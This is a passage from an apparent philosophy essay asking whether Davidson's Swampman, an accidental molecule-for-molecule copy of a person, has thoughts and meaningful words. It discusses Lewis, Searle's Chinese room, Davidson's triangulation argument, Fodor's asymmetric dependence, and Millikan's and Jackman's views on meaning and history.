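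The American philosopher Gilbert Harman disagreed. In *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he counts a thought's relations to things in the world, "including things in the past and future", as part of its role. He called his version "nonsolipsistic", but put the word in brackets as redundant because he thought there was no other way to understand conceptual roles. If he is right, a copy cannot have all the original's roles, because some of them involve things that the original saw and the copy didn't. Someone who counts only present and future relations would have to look at where the copy is and what it can do there.

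A functionalist can therefore give either verdict on the copy. The best argument for narrow roles is that they explain what a body will do next. Millikan, who does not hold this view, describes it as the idea that psychology should study only narrow content because that is what correlates with a person's dispositions. The best argument for wide roles is that we normally want to know more than that. If Anna is waiting at the station, it matters to her whether the person on the train is thinking about *her*.

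These two interests don't compete, which is why the two-factor theory seems to me the more sensible starting point.

### Mad pain and the copy's population

Lewis thought that the role a state plays in an individual does not always settle what state it is. In his 1980 essay "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", he imagined a madman whose pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and who does not want it to stop. He also imagined a Martian who behaves as we do when in pain, but whose pain is the inflation of small cavities in his feet. Lewis wanted to count both as being in pain. The Martian counts because his state plays the role of pain in him. The madman counts because his state plays that role in most people, although it does not in him.

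The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises Lewis's proposal as the claim that x is in pain if and only if x is in a state that plays the pain role in normal members of x's population. But a being may belong to many populations. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists the four things Lewis thought could make a population the appropriate one: it is our own population, the being belongs to it, the being is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species.

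The human population suits an accidental copy in at least two ways, because it is our own population and humans are a natural kind. If the copy is of an ordinary person, it is also unexceptional among humans. But it is doubtful whether the copy belongs to the human population, because it has no human parents. The alternative is to treat it as the only one of its kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says it would be right to work out a unique being's beliefs from the facts about that individual alone.

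A copy of an ordinary person has the same pains and narrow beliefs as the original whether we compare it with humans or only with itself, because its states play the usual human roles in its own body. A copy of the madman is in pain when he is if it counts as human. But if it is one of a kind, it is in a state that leads to mathematics and finger-snapping, so that state is not pain. On Lewis's theory, then, two beings could match particle for particle and only one of them be in pain. Lewis accepted this, and claimed only that duplicates share narrow content when they live under the same laws and are of the same kind.

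Schwitzgebel points out a strange consequence, which is that a madman might end his pain by killing everyone who was not mad, since he would then no longer be exceptional and his state might count as hunger instead. Elliott's *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a different problem. One person in a population of billions makes almost no difference to what is typical, so we could reinterpret that person's states in almost any consistent way without spoiling the theory's fit with the population as a whole. Elliott regards this as a fault in the details, not a reason to give up functionalism. One repair he considers is to give more weight to natural groupings of physical states, which would suit the copy, since its brain states are of the same natural types as everyone else's.

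### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle denied that the right organisation is enough for understanding. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) argues against the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so, because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants.

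Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. They are information about restaurants, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know this. A set of rules in English tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. He gets so good at this that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese, though he does everything that a computer following the same rules would do. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

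Block objected to a crude program that looks up its replies in a table, so a better program might escape his objection. Searle means his argument to cover every program, because a person could follow any program's rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

A common response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that he is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. If someone replies that a subsystem in him understands it, he says that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, while his English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if taking in and giving out information were enough for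 understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

Searle's memorising answer is weaker than it looks. His sincere denial, in English, that he understands Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it, since the two sides disagree about what the subsystem knows. But he is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe in this extra understanding. A functionalist can do better by pointing out that Searle is not organised like a Chinese speaker, because his Chinese symbols have the right connections with one another but hardly any with the rest of his mind. The Chinese word for hamburger does not make him hungry, and he would not use it if he saw one.

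Defenders of the robot reply try to supply some of those connections by imagining the computer inside a robot that has a television camera and limbs and can walk about, hammer nails and eat. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot and follow rules as before. Some of the symbols would now come from the camera, and some of those he handed back would move the legs, but he would know none of this. He also remarks that defenders of the reply give up the view he was attacking, since they make understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on symbols. This is true, but most functionalists never held that symbols alone were enough, and the definitions of pain and worry above already mention injury and wincing.

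Another reply gets closer to an exact copy. Suppose the program simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who does this with water pipes, turning valves according to a rule book until the right answer comes out. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

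Searle thinks understanding depends on causal powers of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves. Other materials might have the same powers, but we could only find out by investigating. The comparison is not entirely fair, because chemists can test for the sugar that a leaf makes, and Searle offers no similar test for understanding. He says an artificial machine could think if it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." An accidental copy has all the causal powers of its original's brain, so Searle has no reason to deny that it understands, although he would deny that a computer running a perfect simulation of the same brain does.

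The man in Searle's Chinese room has a human brain, with all the general powers that Searle thinks understanding requires, but he still can't read Chinese. He never learned the language, and his brain lacks the connections that a Chinese speaker's brain has. People normally form these connections by learning, but a copy of a Chinese speaker has them without having learned anything.

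## Whether meaning requires a history of learning

Learning a language changes a person's brain, but Davidson thinks it also does something that no examination of the brain could reveal, which is to give the person's words their meaning. An accidental copy has the brain that learning produced in its original. If Davidson is right, what it says is still only noise. His argument has five steps:

1. A speaker's words mean something only if the speaker learned or used at least some of them in dealing with the things they apply to.
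2. When Swampman leaves the swamp, it has never learned or used a word or dealt with anything.
3. So the sounds it makes mean nothing.
4. Nothing can have thoughts unless it has a language.
5. So Swampman has no thoughts.

Davidson did not number these steps, and the fourth comes from another essay, "Rational Animals" (1982), where he argues that a creature can think only if it can interpret what others say. The first step allows that people can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. But Davidson thinks that words learned at second hand depend on other words learned in contact with things, and that "all thought and language must have a foundation in such direct historical connections". *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography* (Leclerc, 2005) quotes a reply to critics, published in 2001, in which a history of encounters with some of the things we talk about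 is still central to his view.

Davidson adds that his arguments for this claim do not depend on science fiction. Swampman only illustrates the first step, so someone who finds the verdict on Swampman incredible still has to answer those arguments.

### Interpreting a stranger

One of those arguments starts from radical interpretation, in which two people who speak unrelated languages have to learn to communicate without a dictionary or a translator. The listener has only the speaker's behaviour and their shared surroundings to go on. If the speaker accepts a sentence only when the moon is in view, the listener can guess that it means the moon is there. The listener has to assume that the speaker is consistent and mostly right about what is in plain view, because the listener couldn't interpret someone who was wrong about everything. As the guesses accumulate, they form a theory that gives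 the conditions under which each sentence the speaker might utter would be true.

Davidson then claims, more controversially, that the facts an interpreter relies on also help to settle what the words mean, so that in the most basic cases a word applies to whatever regularly causes the speaker to use it. Ludwig calls radical interpretation the centrepiece of Davidson's philosophy and connects it with Davidson's conviction that language is essentially public and that we must therefore understand meaning from other people's point of view. Anyone who thinks a word could have a meaning that no observer could discover will not accept Davidson's claim.

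Even someone who agrees with Davidson may wonder how this counts against Swampman, since Swampman would be easy to interpret. It would say "moon" when it saw the moon and "house" when it saw a house, and a stranger could work out its language as quickly as the original's without knowing where it had picked the language up. In "First Person Authority" (1984), Davidson remarks that it makes no difference whether the speaker in his example uses a native tongue, since "his past social situation is irrelevant". He meant that the speaker's old community doesn't matter, not that the speaker could do without a past. Still, the interpreter he describes makes little use of the speaker's past.

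### Two creatures and a table

Davidson's second argument concerns what he called triangulation. Suppose a child is learning to say "table" when there is a table in the room. Light travels from the table to the child's eyes and stimulates nerves, and the child says the word. Why say that the child is responding to the table, and not to the light or the nerve signals? The nerve signals may even seem the better candidate, because the right signals would produce the word even if there were no table.

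Davidson thinks that what the child is responding to depends on a second creature. The child responds to different tables in similar ways. The child's teacher also finds tables similar, and finds the child's responses to them similar. If we trace the causes of the child's response and the causes of the teacher's, they meet at the table, so that is what the child is responding to. Davidson stresses that the second creature is needed for there to be any fact about what the child has in mind, not just for the teacher to find it out.

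This is still not enough for thought. A dog trained to salivate at the sound of a bell is in much the same position as the child, and Davidson denies that dogs have beliefs. He thinks that a creature with beliefs must understand that a belief can be wrong. A man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty, is surprised because he sees that his belief was false. He therefore has some idea of how things are apart from what he believes. Davidson holds that we get this idea only by communicating with others about a shared world. He compares someone without this idea to a person bolted to the ground, who can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. A person who can move can take a second bearing, and another speaker does something similar for our thoughts. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove that this is the only way to get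 the idea of objective truth.

If both arguments are sound, thinking requires dealings with other speakers and with things around them, but it is harder to see why those dealings must lie in the past. Suppose ten minutes after the lightning, Swampman stands in front of a house with one of Davidson's friends. The friend says the roof needs mending, and Swampman looks up and replies that the chimney is worse. They are responding to the same house and to each other, as triangulation requires. Leclerc distinguishes three forms of triangulation: between creatures without language, between a child and a teacher, and between two adults who have no language in common. Swampman doesn't fit any of them well, because it behaves like an adult who already shares the friend's language. Davidson can say that it has not yet acquired anything from the exchange, but that assumes meaning has to be acquired,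 which is what the argument was supposed to show.

### Sunburn

Putnam concluded from Twin Earth that meanings are not in the head. Davidson accepted that outside things help to determine what a person means, but he still held that a thought could be a state of the person's body. He compared this to sunburn, which is a condition of the skin even though it has to be caused by the sun. A lamp could leave someone else's skin in exactly the same condition, but that person would not be sunburned.

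On Davidson's view, a belief about houses is a state of the body that we identify partly by what caused it. Each particular thought is a physical event, but two people can have physically similar events inside them without having the same thought. Swampman has a brain state just like the one that was Davidson's belief that his house was near. Because it has the wrong causes, it is not that belief, and Davidson thinks it is not any other belief either.

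Leclerc objects that the comparison ignores the fact that beliefs are about something and skin isn't. He is right about the difference, but Davidson meant the comparison to show only that we can describe a thing by its causes without making those causes part of it, and it does show that. Leclerc also argues that if Swampman's brain is the same as Davidson's, and mental events are physical events in the brain, then their minds cannot differ. But their minds can differ, just as only one of the two burns is a sunburn even though each is a condition of somebody's skin. Leclerc's objection would succeed against the stronger claim that the present state of the brain fixes the mind, but Davidson rejects that claim. For Davidson, he and Swampman do differ physically, because their causal histories differ.

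A burn from a lamp hurts and peels just as a sunburn does, despite its different origin. Similarly, Swampman's brain states will take it to Davidson's house whether or not they are beliefs. Leclerc asks how Swampman could form the intention to use words it does not understand in sentences it has never heard. Davidson would presumably answer that it forms no such intention and that its body simply produces the sentences. That answer is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that the obvious explanation of why Swampman turned left, that it wanted to go home and believed home was that way, is false.

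Davidson had already discussed a case of this kind in "Rational Animals", where he says that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This would be a mistake, partly because a missile has nothing like the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have. Swampman has the whole range, so this is not a reason to deny that Swampman has beliefs.

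### How long Swampman has to wait

Davidson says in his footnote that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history, but he doesn't say how much. Following the words "house", "water" and "Anna" through Swampman's first year may help show how much he needs. Anna is a friend of Davidson's who is living abroad when lightning strikes.

| Word | After an hour | After a month | After a year |
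|---|---|---|---|
| "house" | It has walked into one house and remarked on the roof | It has lived there and talked about other houses | It has had the roof mended and quarrelled with the builder |
| "water" | It has drunk a glass | It has drunk, washed and cooked with water every day | It has done so all year, and watered a garden |
| "Anna" | It has not met Anna or heard anyone mention her | It has heard friends talk about her | It has met her on a visit home |

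"Anna" is the clearest of the three. In the first hour nothing connects Swampman with her, so when it says "I must write to Anna", it is not talking about her. A month later it has heard other people use the name and can use it to refer to whoever they mean, as we all do with people we have never met. Time alone would not be enough. If nobody had ever mentioned Anna and she had never come home, the name would still refer to nobody after a year.

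"Water" is more difficult, because there are many glasses and none of them is special. In a related case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls slow switching, someone secretly moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. At first his word "water" still refers to the water back home, but after he has lived there long enough, it refers to XYZ. The usual view is that this change is gradual. Oscar needs time partly because the new use of his word has to displace an old one. Swampman's word has no old use, so Swampman's first glass might do more to determine what the word refers to than Oscar's first glass of XYZ does. The philosopher Henry Jackman makes a similar point in his talk *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*. He says that Swampman's lack of any history is different from having learned its words in a void.

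Jackman also thinks that the meaning of "house" depends less on contact than the meaning of "water" does, because something is a house mainly because of how people use it. If we found people on another planet living in buildings made of unfamiliar materials, we would be right to call those buildings houses. He suggests that a copy of Davidson on an uninhabited planet might therefore think about houses and toasters, though not about the city of Memphis. If so, Swampman might not need even the first hour to mean houses by "house".

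Davidson could object to taking the words one at a time. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he argues that we cannot acquire beliefs one by one. To believe that something is a cat, one has to know a good deal about cats and animals, so a large part of a mind has to appear together. He also says we lack a vocabulary for the stages between an infant without thoughts and a child with them. This is a reasonable reason not to name a date, since a change can be real without a sharp beginning.

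A further difficulty, separate from vagueness, is that Swampman never learns the words it started with. A child learning "house" gets better at using the word. At first the child may call a shed a house, and later stops. Swampman uses the word perfectly from its first minute, so a year of living in a house does not teach it the word. If the first step of Davidson's argument requires a speaker to have *learned* some words, Swampman's original words will never meet the requirement. If using a word in the presence of the right things is enough, the first use seems to be as good as the hundredth. Davidson could reply that only a settled pattern of use gives a word its meaning. But the pattern is already settled in Swampman's brain, and the year only adds instances of it.

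Jackman concludes that Swampman's words can have meaning from the start. Interpreters often work out what a remark means by watching how the speaker uses the same words later, assuming that their meaning hasn't changed. So Swampman's first "water" can mean water because he will go on to use the word for water. Jackman thinks past use normally outweighs expected future use, which is why someone newly arrived on Twin Earth does not mean XYZ by "water", but Swampman has no past use to outweigh his future use.

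This fits what interpreters do, but it can be read in two ways. If later events settle what the first remark meant, then a copy destroyed after a minute meant nothing, while another that behaved identically for that minute and survived meant something, which is hard to believe. If what Swampman *would* go on to say is enough, then its present dispositions settle the meaning and later events are irrelevant. Jerry Fodor, who reached the opposite verdict to Davidson's, thought that such dispositions were what mattered.

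### Ludwig's objections

Ludwig accepts that Swampman recognises nobody and never learned the word "house", but denies that Swampman therefore means nothing by it. That would follow only if a person had to learn a word to mean something by it, and he asks what learning involves. If it involves reflecting on what a word means and coming to see it, we learned very little of our vocabulary. If it is any causal process that leaves us disposed to use the word as we do, then Swampman meets this requirement as well as anyone else.

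Davidson's answer is that the causal process must connect the word with houses, which lightning does not do. But Ludwig is right that the Swampman passage gives no reason for this requirement. The reason has to come from the argument about interpretation, which Ludwig also rejects but discusses elsewhere. Ludwig thinks the story on its own gives Davidson no support, because our untutored intuitions do not settle whether Swampman has thoughts. Jackman disagrees about the intuitions. He finds it very natural to credit Swampman with thoughts, and points out how odd it would be to say that we could not hold it responsible for what it does.

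Ludwig then asks whether the copy *could* think, and imagines being the copy himself. He would be wrong about a great deal, but he could work out what he had wrong, and he would still have thoughts. He could think about things he had seen since he appeared, and through them about other things, such as whoever made the keyboard in front of him. He finds nothing incoherent in this.

It may seem that Ludwig is only imagining himself in the copy's place and lending it his own thoughts. He replies that the case requires this, since he is imagining having the same thoughts with a quite different past. He says we would notice any obvious contradiction in that. This is fair, but contradictions are not always obvious. In 1750, a person could have imagined water that was not H2O without noticing anything wrong. Ludwig allows for this by claiming only that the copy could have thoughts unless some equally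 obvious or more basic principle rules it out. So his exercise puts the burden of proof on Davidson, but it doesn't refute the argument from interpretation.

He argues that Twin Earth does not supply such a principle. At most it shows that thoughts involving names, words like "this" and words for natural kinds depend on things outside the thinker. To conclude that every thought does, we would have to assume that if some contents depend on outside things, all of them do, and he finds nothing to recommend this assumption. He calls the thoughts that would survive the loss of our history and surroundings "Cartesian Thoughts", after Descartes. He considers them the most fundamental kind because we can know that we have them without investigating the world, and because we rely on them when we decide what to do. He does not list them, but a plausible example is the belief that square pegs do not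 fit round holes.

Ludwig calls it an empirical question whether the copy thinks, and his argument is not meant to show that it does. If our concept of thought guaranteed that the right physical state was enough, we would intuitively judge that Swampman thinks, but he finds that our intuitions don't settle the matter.

No experiment on the copy could settle whether it understands what the original understands, because it would give the same answers and produce the same brain scans. We could study ordinary people to discover which brain states go with which thoughts, and whether that connection ever seems to depend on anything except the present state of the brain. If it never did, we would have some reason to extend the connection to the copy. But everyone we could study has a past, so someone who thinks the past matters will say that the studies left out the only case in dispute, a mind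 with no history of learning.

### Knowing that one has thoughts

If thinking requires a past, it may be hard to explain how people can be so sure that they think. The blog post *External Conditions on Meaningfulness* (2011) makes this into an argument against every theory on which thought depends on something beyond the present individual. For a theory like Davidson's, it runs as follows:

1. I can know just by introspection that I have meaningful thoughts.
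2. If I also know that thought requires a certain kind of past, I can infer that I have had such a past.
3. But I cannot find out just by introspection that I have had a past, even if philosophical reflection has told me what thought requires.
4. So thought does not require a past.

The argument resembles one that Michael McKinsey published in 1991 about the claim that thoughts depend on a person's surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually state that version in terms of water. If Oscar can tell by reflection alone that he is thinking about water, and that only someone in a world with water could do so, then he can also discover by reflection alone that there is water, which seems absurd.

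Davidson answers such problems about self-knowledge by arguing that a speaker's words get their meaning from what she regularly applies them to, so she cannot be wrong most of the time about what she means. The philosopher Tyler Burge added that some judgements about one's own thoughts are made true by the act of judging. Someone who judges "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" has to think that water is wet in order to make the judgement. The outside facts that determine the content of the thought also determine the content of the judgement, so the two contents must match.

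This explains how Oscar can know *what* he is thinking without knowing any chemistry. It does less to explain how anyone knows *that* they are thinking, if a creature without a past could be in exactly the same internal state and not be thinking. The post's author makes this distinction in the comments and sees a serious problem only for theories on which such a creature would not be thinking.

One commenter replies that Swampman is not mistaken about anything, because if it has no thoughts, it cannot falsely think that it has them. This is correct, and it means that nobody ever wrongly believes that they think. But it is little comfort to someone who wonders whether they are in Swampman's position. Jackman observes in *Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification* that on Davidson's view, it is not enough that we *seem* to have beliefs. It isn't clear that Swampman can even seem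 to itself to have them. If seeming is a kind of judgement, Swampman can't, because it makes no judgements. If seeming is a kind of feeling, perhaps Swampman does have it, and Leclerc grants that it has sensations and conscious experiences. But then one cannot tell from the feeling whether one thinks.

Another reply is that we may need evidence about the world to know that thought requires a past, just as we needed chemistry to know that water is H2O. If so, it would not be absurd to learn something about one's past from the theory, because the theory itself would depend on such evidence. This reply suits theories based on biology better than it suits Davidson, who relies mostly on reflection about interpretation, although he did say that his case for connecting thought with language draws partly on what we know about creatures like us. The post's author doubts that the comparison with water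 works. "Water" turned out to name a substance with a hidden nature, but he suggests that "meaningful thought" is more like "watery stuff", which applies to anything that fits the description.

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright raise a different objection. They accept that the conclusion may follow from premises we are entitled to believe, but deny that we can always use such premises to establish it. Someone who reads 20 degrees on a thermometer cannot use the reading to show that the thermometer works, because they already assumed that it works when they trusted the reading. Similarly, someone who is sure that they are thinking may already be assuming that they are an ordinary person with an ordinary past. Wright holds that we are entitled to assume this unless we have a particular reason to doubt it.

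A related reply is that knowledge requires us to rule out only possibilities that are relevant in the circumstances. A driver in normal countryside can know that the building by the road is a barn without checking that it isn't a painted front. Accidental copies are much less likely than painted fronts, and Ludwig remarks that the universe could die before one appeared.

Some externalists would give up the first premise instead. They think philosophers have overrated introspection, and they can cite psychological research showing that people can be badly wrong about their own minds. But the people in that research were wrong about which states they were in or why they had acted as they did, not about whether they had any thoughts at all.

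The replies about default entitlement and relevant possibilities are the most promising, because they allow that ordinary people can know that they think without first proving that they have a past. But an externalist who uses these replies has to say that a person's right to be sure that they are thinking depends on an assumption about events before today. Most people would say that they were more certain of their thoughts than of anything that happened yesterday. Davidson's argument would require them to reverse that order, and it relies on a claim about learning that his own footnote makes difficult to apply.

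## Whether links to present surroundings can replace a past

Swampman leaves the swamp with no history of dealing with water. But if someone handed it a glass of water, it would say "water", because its brain is already set up to respond that way. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that content depends on how a thinker would respond to things rather than on its past responses. If he is right, Davidson was wrong to look for meaning in the past, and the copy can understand "water" without that history.

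### What would cause the thought

Fodor holds, roughly, that a thought means whatever would cause it in possible situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. Water has never caused Swampman to say "water", but water is what would cause Swampman to say it in the situations closest to its own, so Fodor concludes that Swampman means water by the word. *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice* quotes him as adding that Swampman thinks that it is Wednesday and thinks that radical interpretation is possible. He makes an exception only for demonstrative thoughts, such as "that chimney is worse", whose content depends on what actually caused them.

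In *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, Brook and Stainton (1997) point out that Fodor's book contains two accounts of content. On one, a "dog" thought is about dogs because of an actual causal link with a dog. On the other, it is enough that the thinker would have had the thought if a dog had been there. A new copy's thoughts have content only on the second account, which Fodor endorses when he discusses Swampman.

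Another reason to like this account is that it could explain how people think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. No unicorn has ever caused a thought, so people who think about unicorns, like the copy, have had no past contact with what they think about. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, explains that Fodor could say these thoughts are about unicorns because unicorns would cause them if there were any. Putnam doubts that this works for every imaginary thing. In *A Theory of Reference*, he argues that it isn't clear that the idea of magical powers even makes sense, so it isn't clear what a witch would cause anyone to say.

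### Foxes that look like dogs

As it stands, Fodor's rule includes too much in a thought's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a distant fox in poor light, which may cause someone to think "dog". If a thought means whatever would cause it, this one means *dog or fox*, and the person who takes the fox for a dog is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The rule would make mistakes impossible, and it is hard to see how a creature that could never misapply a word could understand it.

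Fodor's solution was a condition that he called asymmetric dependence. A fox causes the thought only because people mistake foxes for dogs, but dogs do not cause it because people mistake them for foxes. In outline, a mental symbol means *dog* if:

1. It is a law, though one with exceptions, that dogs cause the symbol to occur.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped causing it, dogs could carry on.
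3. This dependence holds at the time in question and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but that doesn't make saliva mean *food*. An accidental copy can also meet the condition, because its responses to dogs and foxes depend on one another from its first moment in the same way as the original's.

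Aydede lists a further condition from Fodor's 1990 version: things other than dogs must sometimes *actually* cause the symbol. A copy that is one second old fails this condition, since nothing has yet caused it to think "dog". Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so the copy might have content without meeting them all. But we can't conclude from the 1990 version that it does, and Fodor's later verdict on Swampman makes sense only if he no longer needed the extra condition.

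Critics also complain that Fodor explains meaning in terms of facts that already depend on meaning. Putnam says he would want to know what situation someone had in mind if they asked what would happen if cats didn't cause people to say "cat". He could answer if they meant one in which "cat" referred to something else, but then they would be using reference to explain reference. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, raises the same worry about thoughts of monarch butterflies. We expect monarchs to cause a person's monarch thoughts in nearby situations because we already take those thoughts to be about monarchs.

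Davidson says the copy's words mean nothing, but he would have to agree that it responds to cats, and to pictures of cats, just as the original would. So those responses can't depend on a kind of meaning that only a past could supply. But it is doubtful that the responses alone determine which is basic, the response to cats or the response to pictures of them.

### Oscar and his counterpart change places

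Fodor can apparently accept Putnam's verdict on Oscar and his counterpart as long as each stays on his own planet, since H2O would make one of them say "water" and XYZ the other. But if someone switched them overnight, the counterpart would wake up on Earth surrounded by H2O, and Fodor's rule implies that he would immediately mean H2O by "water". On the usual view of slow switching, the change would take time. Fodor accepted consequences of this kind, which he summed up as "Swampman eats Twins", to keep his verdict on the copy.

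Brook and Stainton think that on Fodor's account the difference between the two men disappears even if nobody moves them. Oscar would call XYZ "water" if he came across it, and his counterpart would call H2O "water", so they have the same dispositions. If someone replies that one man's disposition is linked to H2O and the other's to XYZ, Brook and Stainton answer that nothing either man would do in any situation could reveal this difference. Only an actual causal link with one of the liquids could produce it, and such a link is part of a man's past.

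Fodor thought the laws of nature probably rule out XYZ, in which case he could ignore it. But he admitted that similar cases do occur. For example, people once could not tell jadeite from nephrite and called both jade. Aydede therefore sets the story on Earth, before modern chemistry, and supposes for the sake of argument that XYZ is possible. Two communities live in different parts of a wood and cannot reach each other. One has only H2O and the other only XYZ.

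Fodor suggested that a liquid counts only if the speaker really could come across it. Aydede asks what this implies if a taboo keeps people from using the only mountain pass to it, or if they won't have the means to cross for another twenty generations. Any line between what they could and couldn't reach looks arbitrary. The suggestion also undermines Fodor's treatment of unicorns, since nobody could come across one.

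Fodor also suggested that speakers have a settled policy of using "water" for a single kind of stuff, so they would stop applying it to the second liquid if they could tell the two apart. Aydede replies that a policy already has content, and content is what Fodor was trying to explain. He also argues that people who could tell the liquids apart would no longer have their current dispositions. He concludes that on Fodor's theory both communities mean *H2O or XYZ*.

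Aydede thinks this may not be a drawback, because content of this sort is useful for predicting what people will do. An accidental copy would also understand "water" exactly as its original does. But Putnam's Englishman of 1750 would then have been right when he called a glass of XYZ "water".

Adding a little history to the theory could restore Oscar's mistake. Artiga describes an attempt by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who requires that water caused the thought the first time and would cause it in nearby situations. This excludes XYZ for Oscar, but it also excludes the copy, whose thoughts have had no first cause of the right kind. It has odd results for ordinary people too. If the first animal that made someone think "crocodile" was really a caiman, the thought would be about caimans for the rest of their life, however many crocodiles they saw later.

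### Which encounters count

Millikan had provisionally counted ties to particular things among a thinker's normal features, but she goes on to argue that without a history these ties, which she calls wide dispositions, place no limits on what a thought is about. She first argues that the copy has too few actual encounters with things. Swampman may never learn more about molybdenum or use what it seems to know about it, so its future dealings with molybdenum can't be what makes its thought a thought about molybdenum. Some actual encounters also involve mistakes. If Swampman sees its "wife" in the garden and never discovers that the woman was her sister Elise, that encounter would tie its thought to the wrong person.

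So we have to add encounters that could have happened. But if we add everything that the laws of nature allow, it no longer matters where the copy is, and the point of looking at its surroundings was that this should matter. We need a rule that starts from the actual world and selects some possibilities and not others. Millikan tries out several:

- **Only things that actually exist count.** We then have to decide how much they may change. Davidson's wife could wear a disguise designed so that Swampman never recognised her again. Growers could replace every apple with an oblong orange variety.
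- **Existing things count, wherever they are.** What Swampman is thinking of then depends on whether Davidson's friends have lookalikes in Australia, and on which fruits grow on a distant planet that she calls Gamma, since someone could bring them to Berkeley.
- **Only things within reach count.** Swampman might win the lottery and fly to Australia. If new inventions don't count as means of travel, Millikan asks whether the US patent office decides what is new.

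The same trouble arises over how the copy perceives things. Suppose Swampman emerges nearly blind because the lightning did not copy Davidson's glasses. It seems reasonable to ask what it would recognise with glasses on, but then someone may want to add a telescope or an electron microscope, with instructions for using it. And if we may add instruments that help, we need a reason not to put Swampman among mechanical rabbits, where it would keep thinking "rabbit" with no real rabbit present.

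Millikan argues that anyone who counts only normal conditions must say what those conditions are normal for. Air, daylight and solid ground are normal for human beings, but a visitor to Disneyland has all three and can still be misled by appearances. The normal conditions for recognising something depend on how a particular person learned to recognise it. Millikan can tell a viola from a violin by sight at close range but not from thirty feet away, and a laboratory technician can read instruments that she cannot. Swampman never learned to recognise anything, so no conditions are normal for him in this sense. She concludes that if Davidson's thoughts refer to things, they must do so partly because of his history.

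Some of this vagueness is harmless. A glass is brittle even though it wouldn't break if it were packed in foam. Nobody can list all the circumstances that count, but the doubtful ones rarely affect whether we should call a glass brittle. In Swampman's case, they determine whether he is thinking about one woman or two. Millikan is therefore right that a thinker's dispositions do not settle reference until we know which of them to count.

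It is less clear that only history can determine the right conditions. Davidson's past contained mistakes too, and Millikan doubts that averaging over past encounters would yield the right conditions. She relies instead on her own theory of biological function. Without such a theory, an appeal to the past has much the same problem of selecting which conditions count. There are also principles that do not mention the past, such as Siantonas's (2023) proposal that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one on which the agent is best disposed to know things. This might explain why the mechanical rabbits count for so little, since they put the copy in a poor position to know anything about rabbits. But the lookalikes in Australia would still be a problem until someone specified which situations to test the agent in.

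### Past use where there is a past

In *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, Jackman tries to keep both popular verdicts, that Oscar and his counterpart mean different things by "water" and that Swampman means something by it. He argues that verdicts on such different cases can't contradict each other. They seem to conflict because Davidson and Fodor each assume that whatever settles the meaning in his favourite case settles it in every case. Jackman thinks interpreters weigh several things and usually give past use more weight than dispositions, partly because people want to be consistent and can change their dispositions but not their past.

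Oscar is disposed to call both H2O and XYZ "water", but he has applied the word only to H2O, and he believes that water is a single kind of stuff. If we take him to mean H2O, we don't have to say that he has ever misapplied the word. If he had always lived around a mixture of H2O and XYZ, it would be more plausible that the word covered both.

Dispositions still matter for someone with a past, because past use leaves much of a word's meaning open. Jackman imagines that all magenta objects on Earth have one surface texture and all those on Twin Earth have another. A visitor from Earth has applied "magenta" only to things with the first texture, but it would be strange to say that she was mistaken when she used the word on Twin Earth. She is disposed to go by how things look, and nothing she believes about magenta counts against doing so.

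Swampman has no past use, so Jackman takes what it means to depend on its dispositions towards the things around it. This works for the fruits on Gamma, which it will presumably never come across, but not so well for Elise, whom it may sometimes call its wife. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman (2005) defends the more general view that what people mean can depend partly on later developments. To allow that a copy destroyed after a minute can still have meant something, he could rely instead on what it *would* have gone on to do, but then he too has to say which possibilities count.

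### A copy 20,000 years ago

Jackman tests his proposal on a copy of Davidson that appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet. The copy would never come across a toaster, a house or the city of Berkeley, so its future use of the words for them couldn't give those words their meaning.

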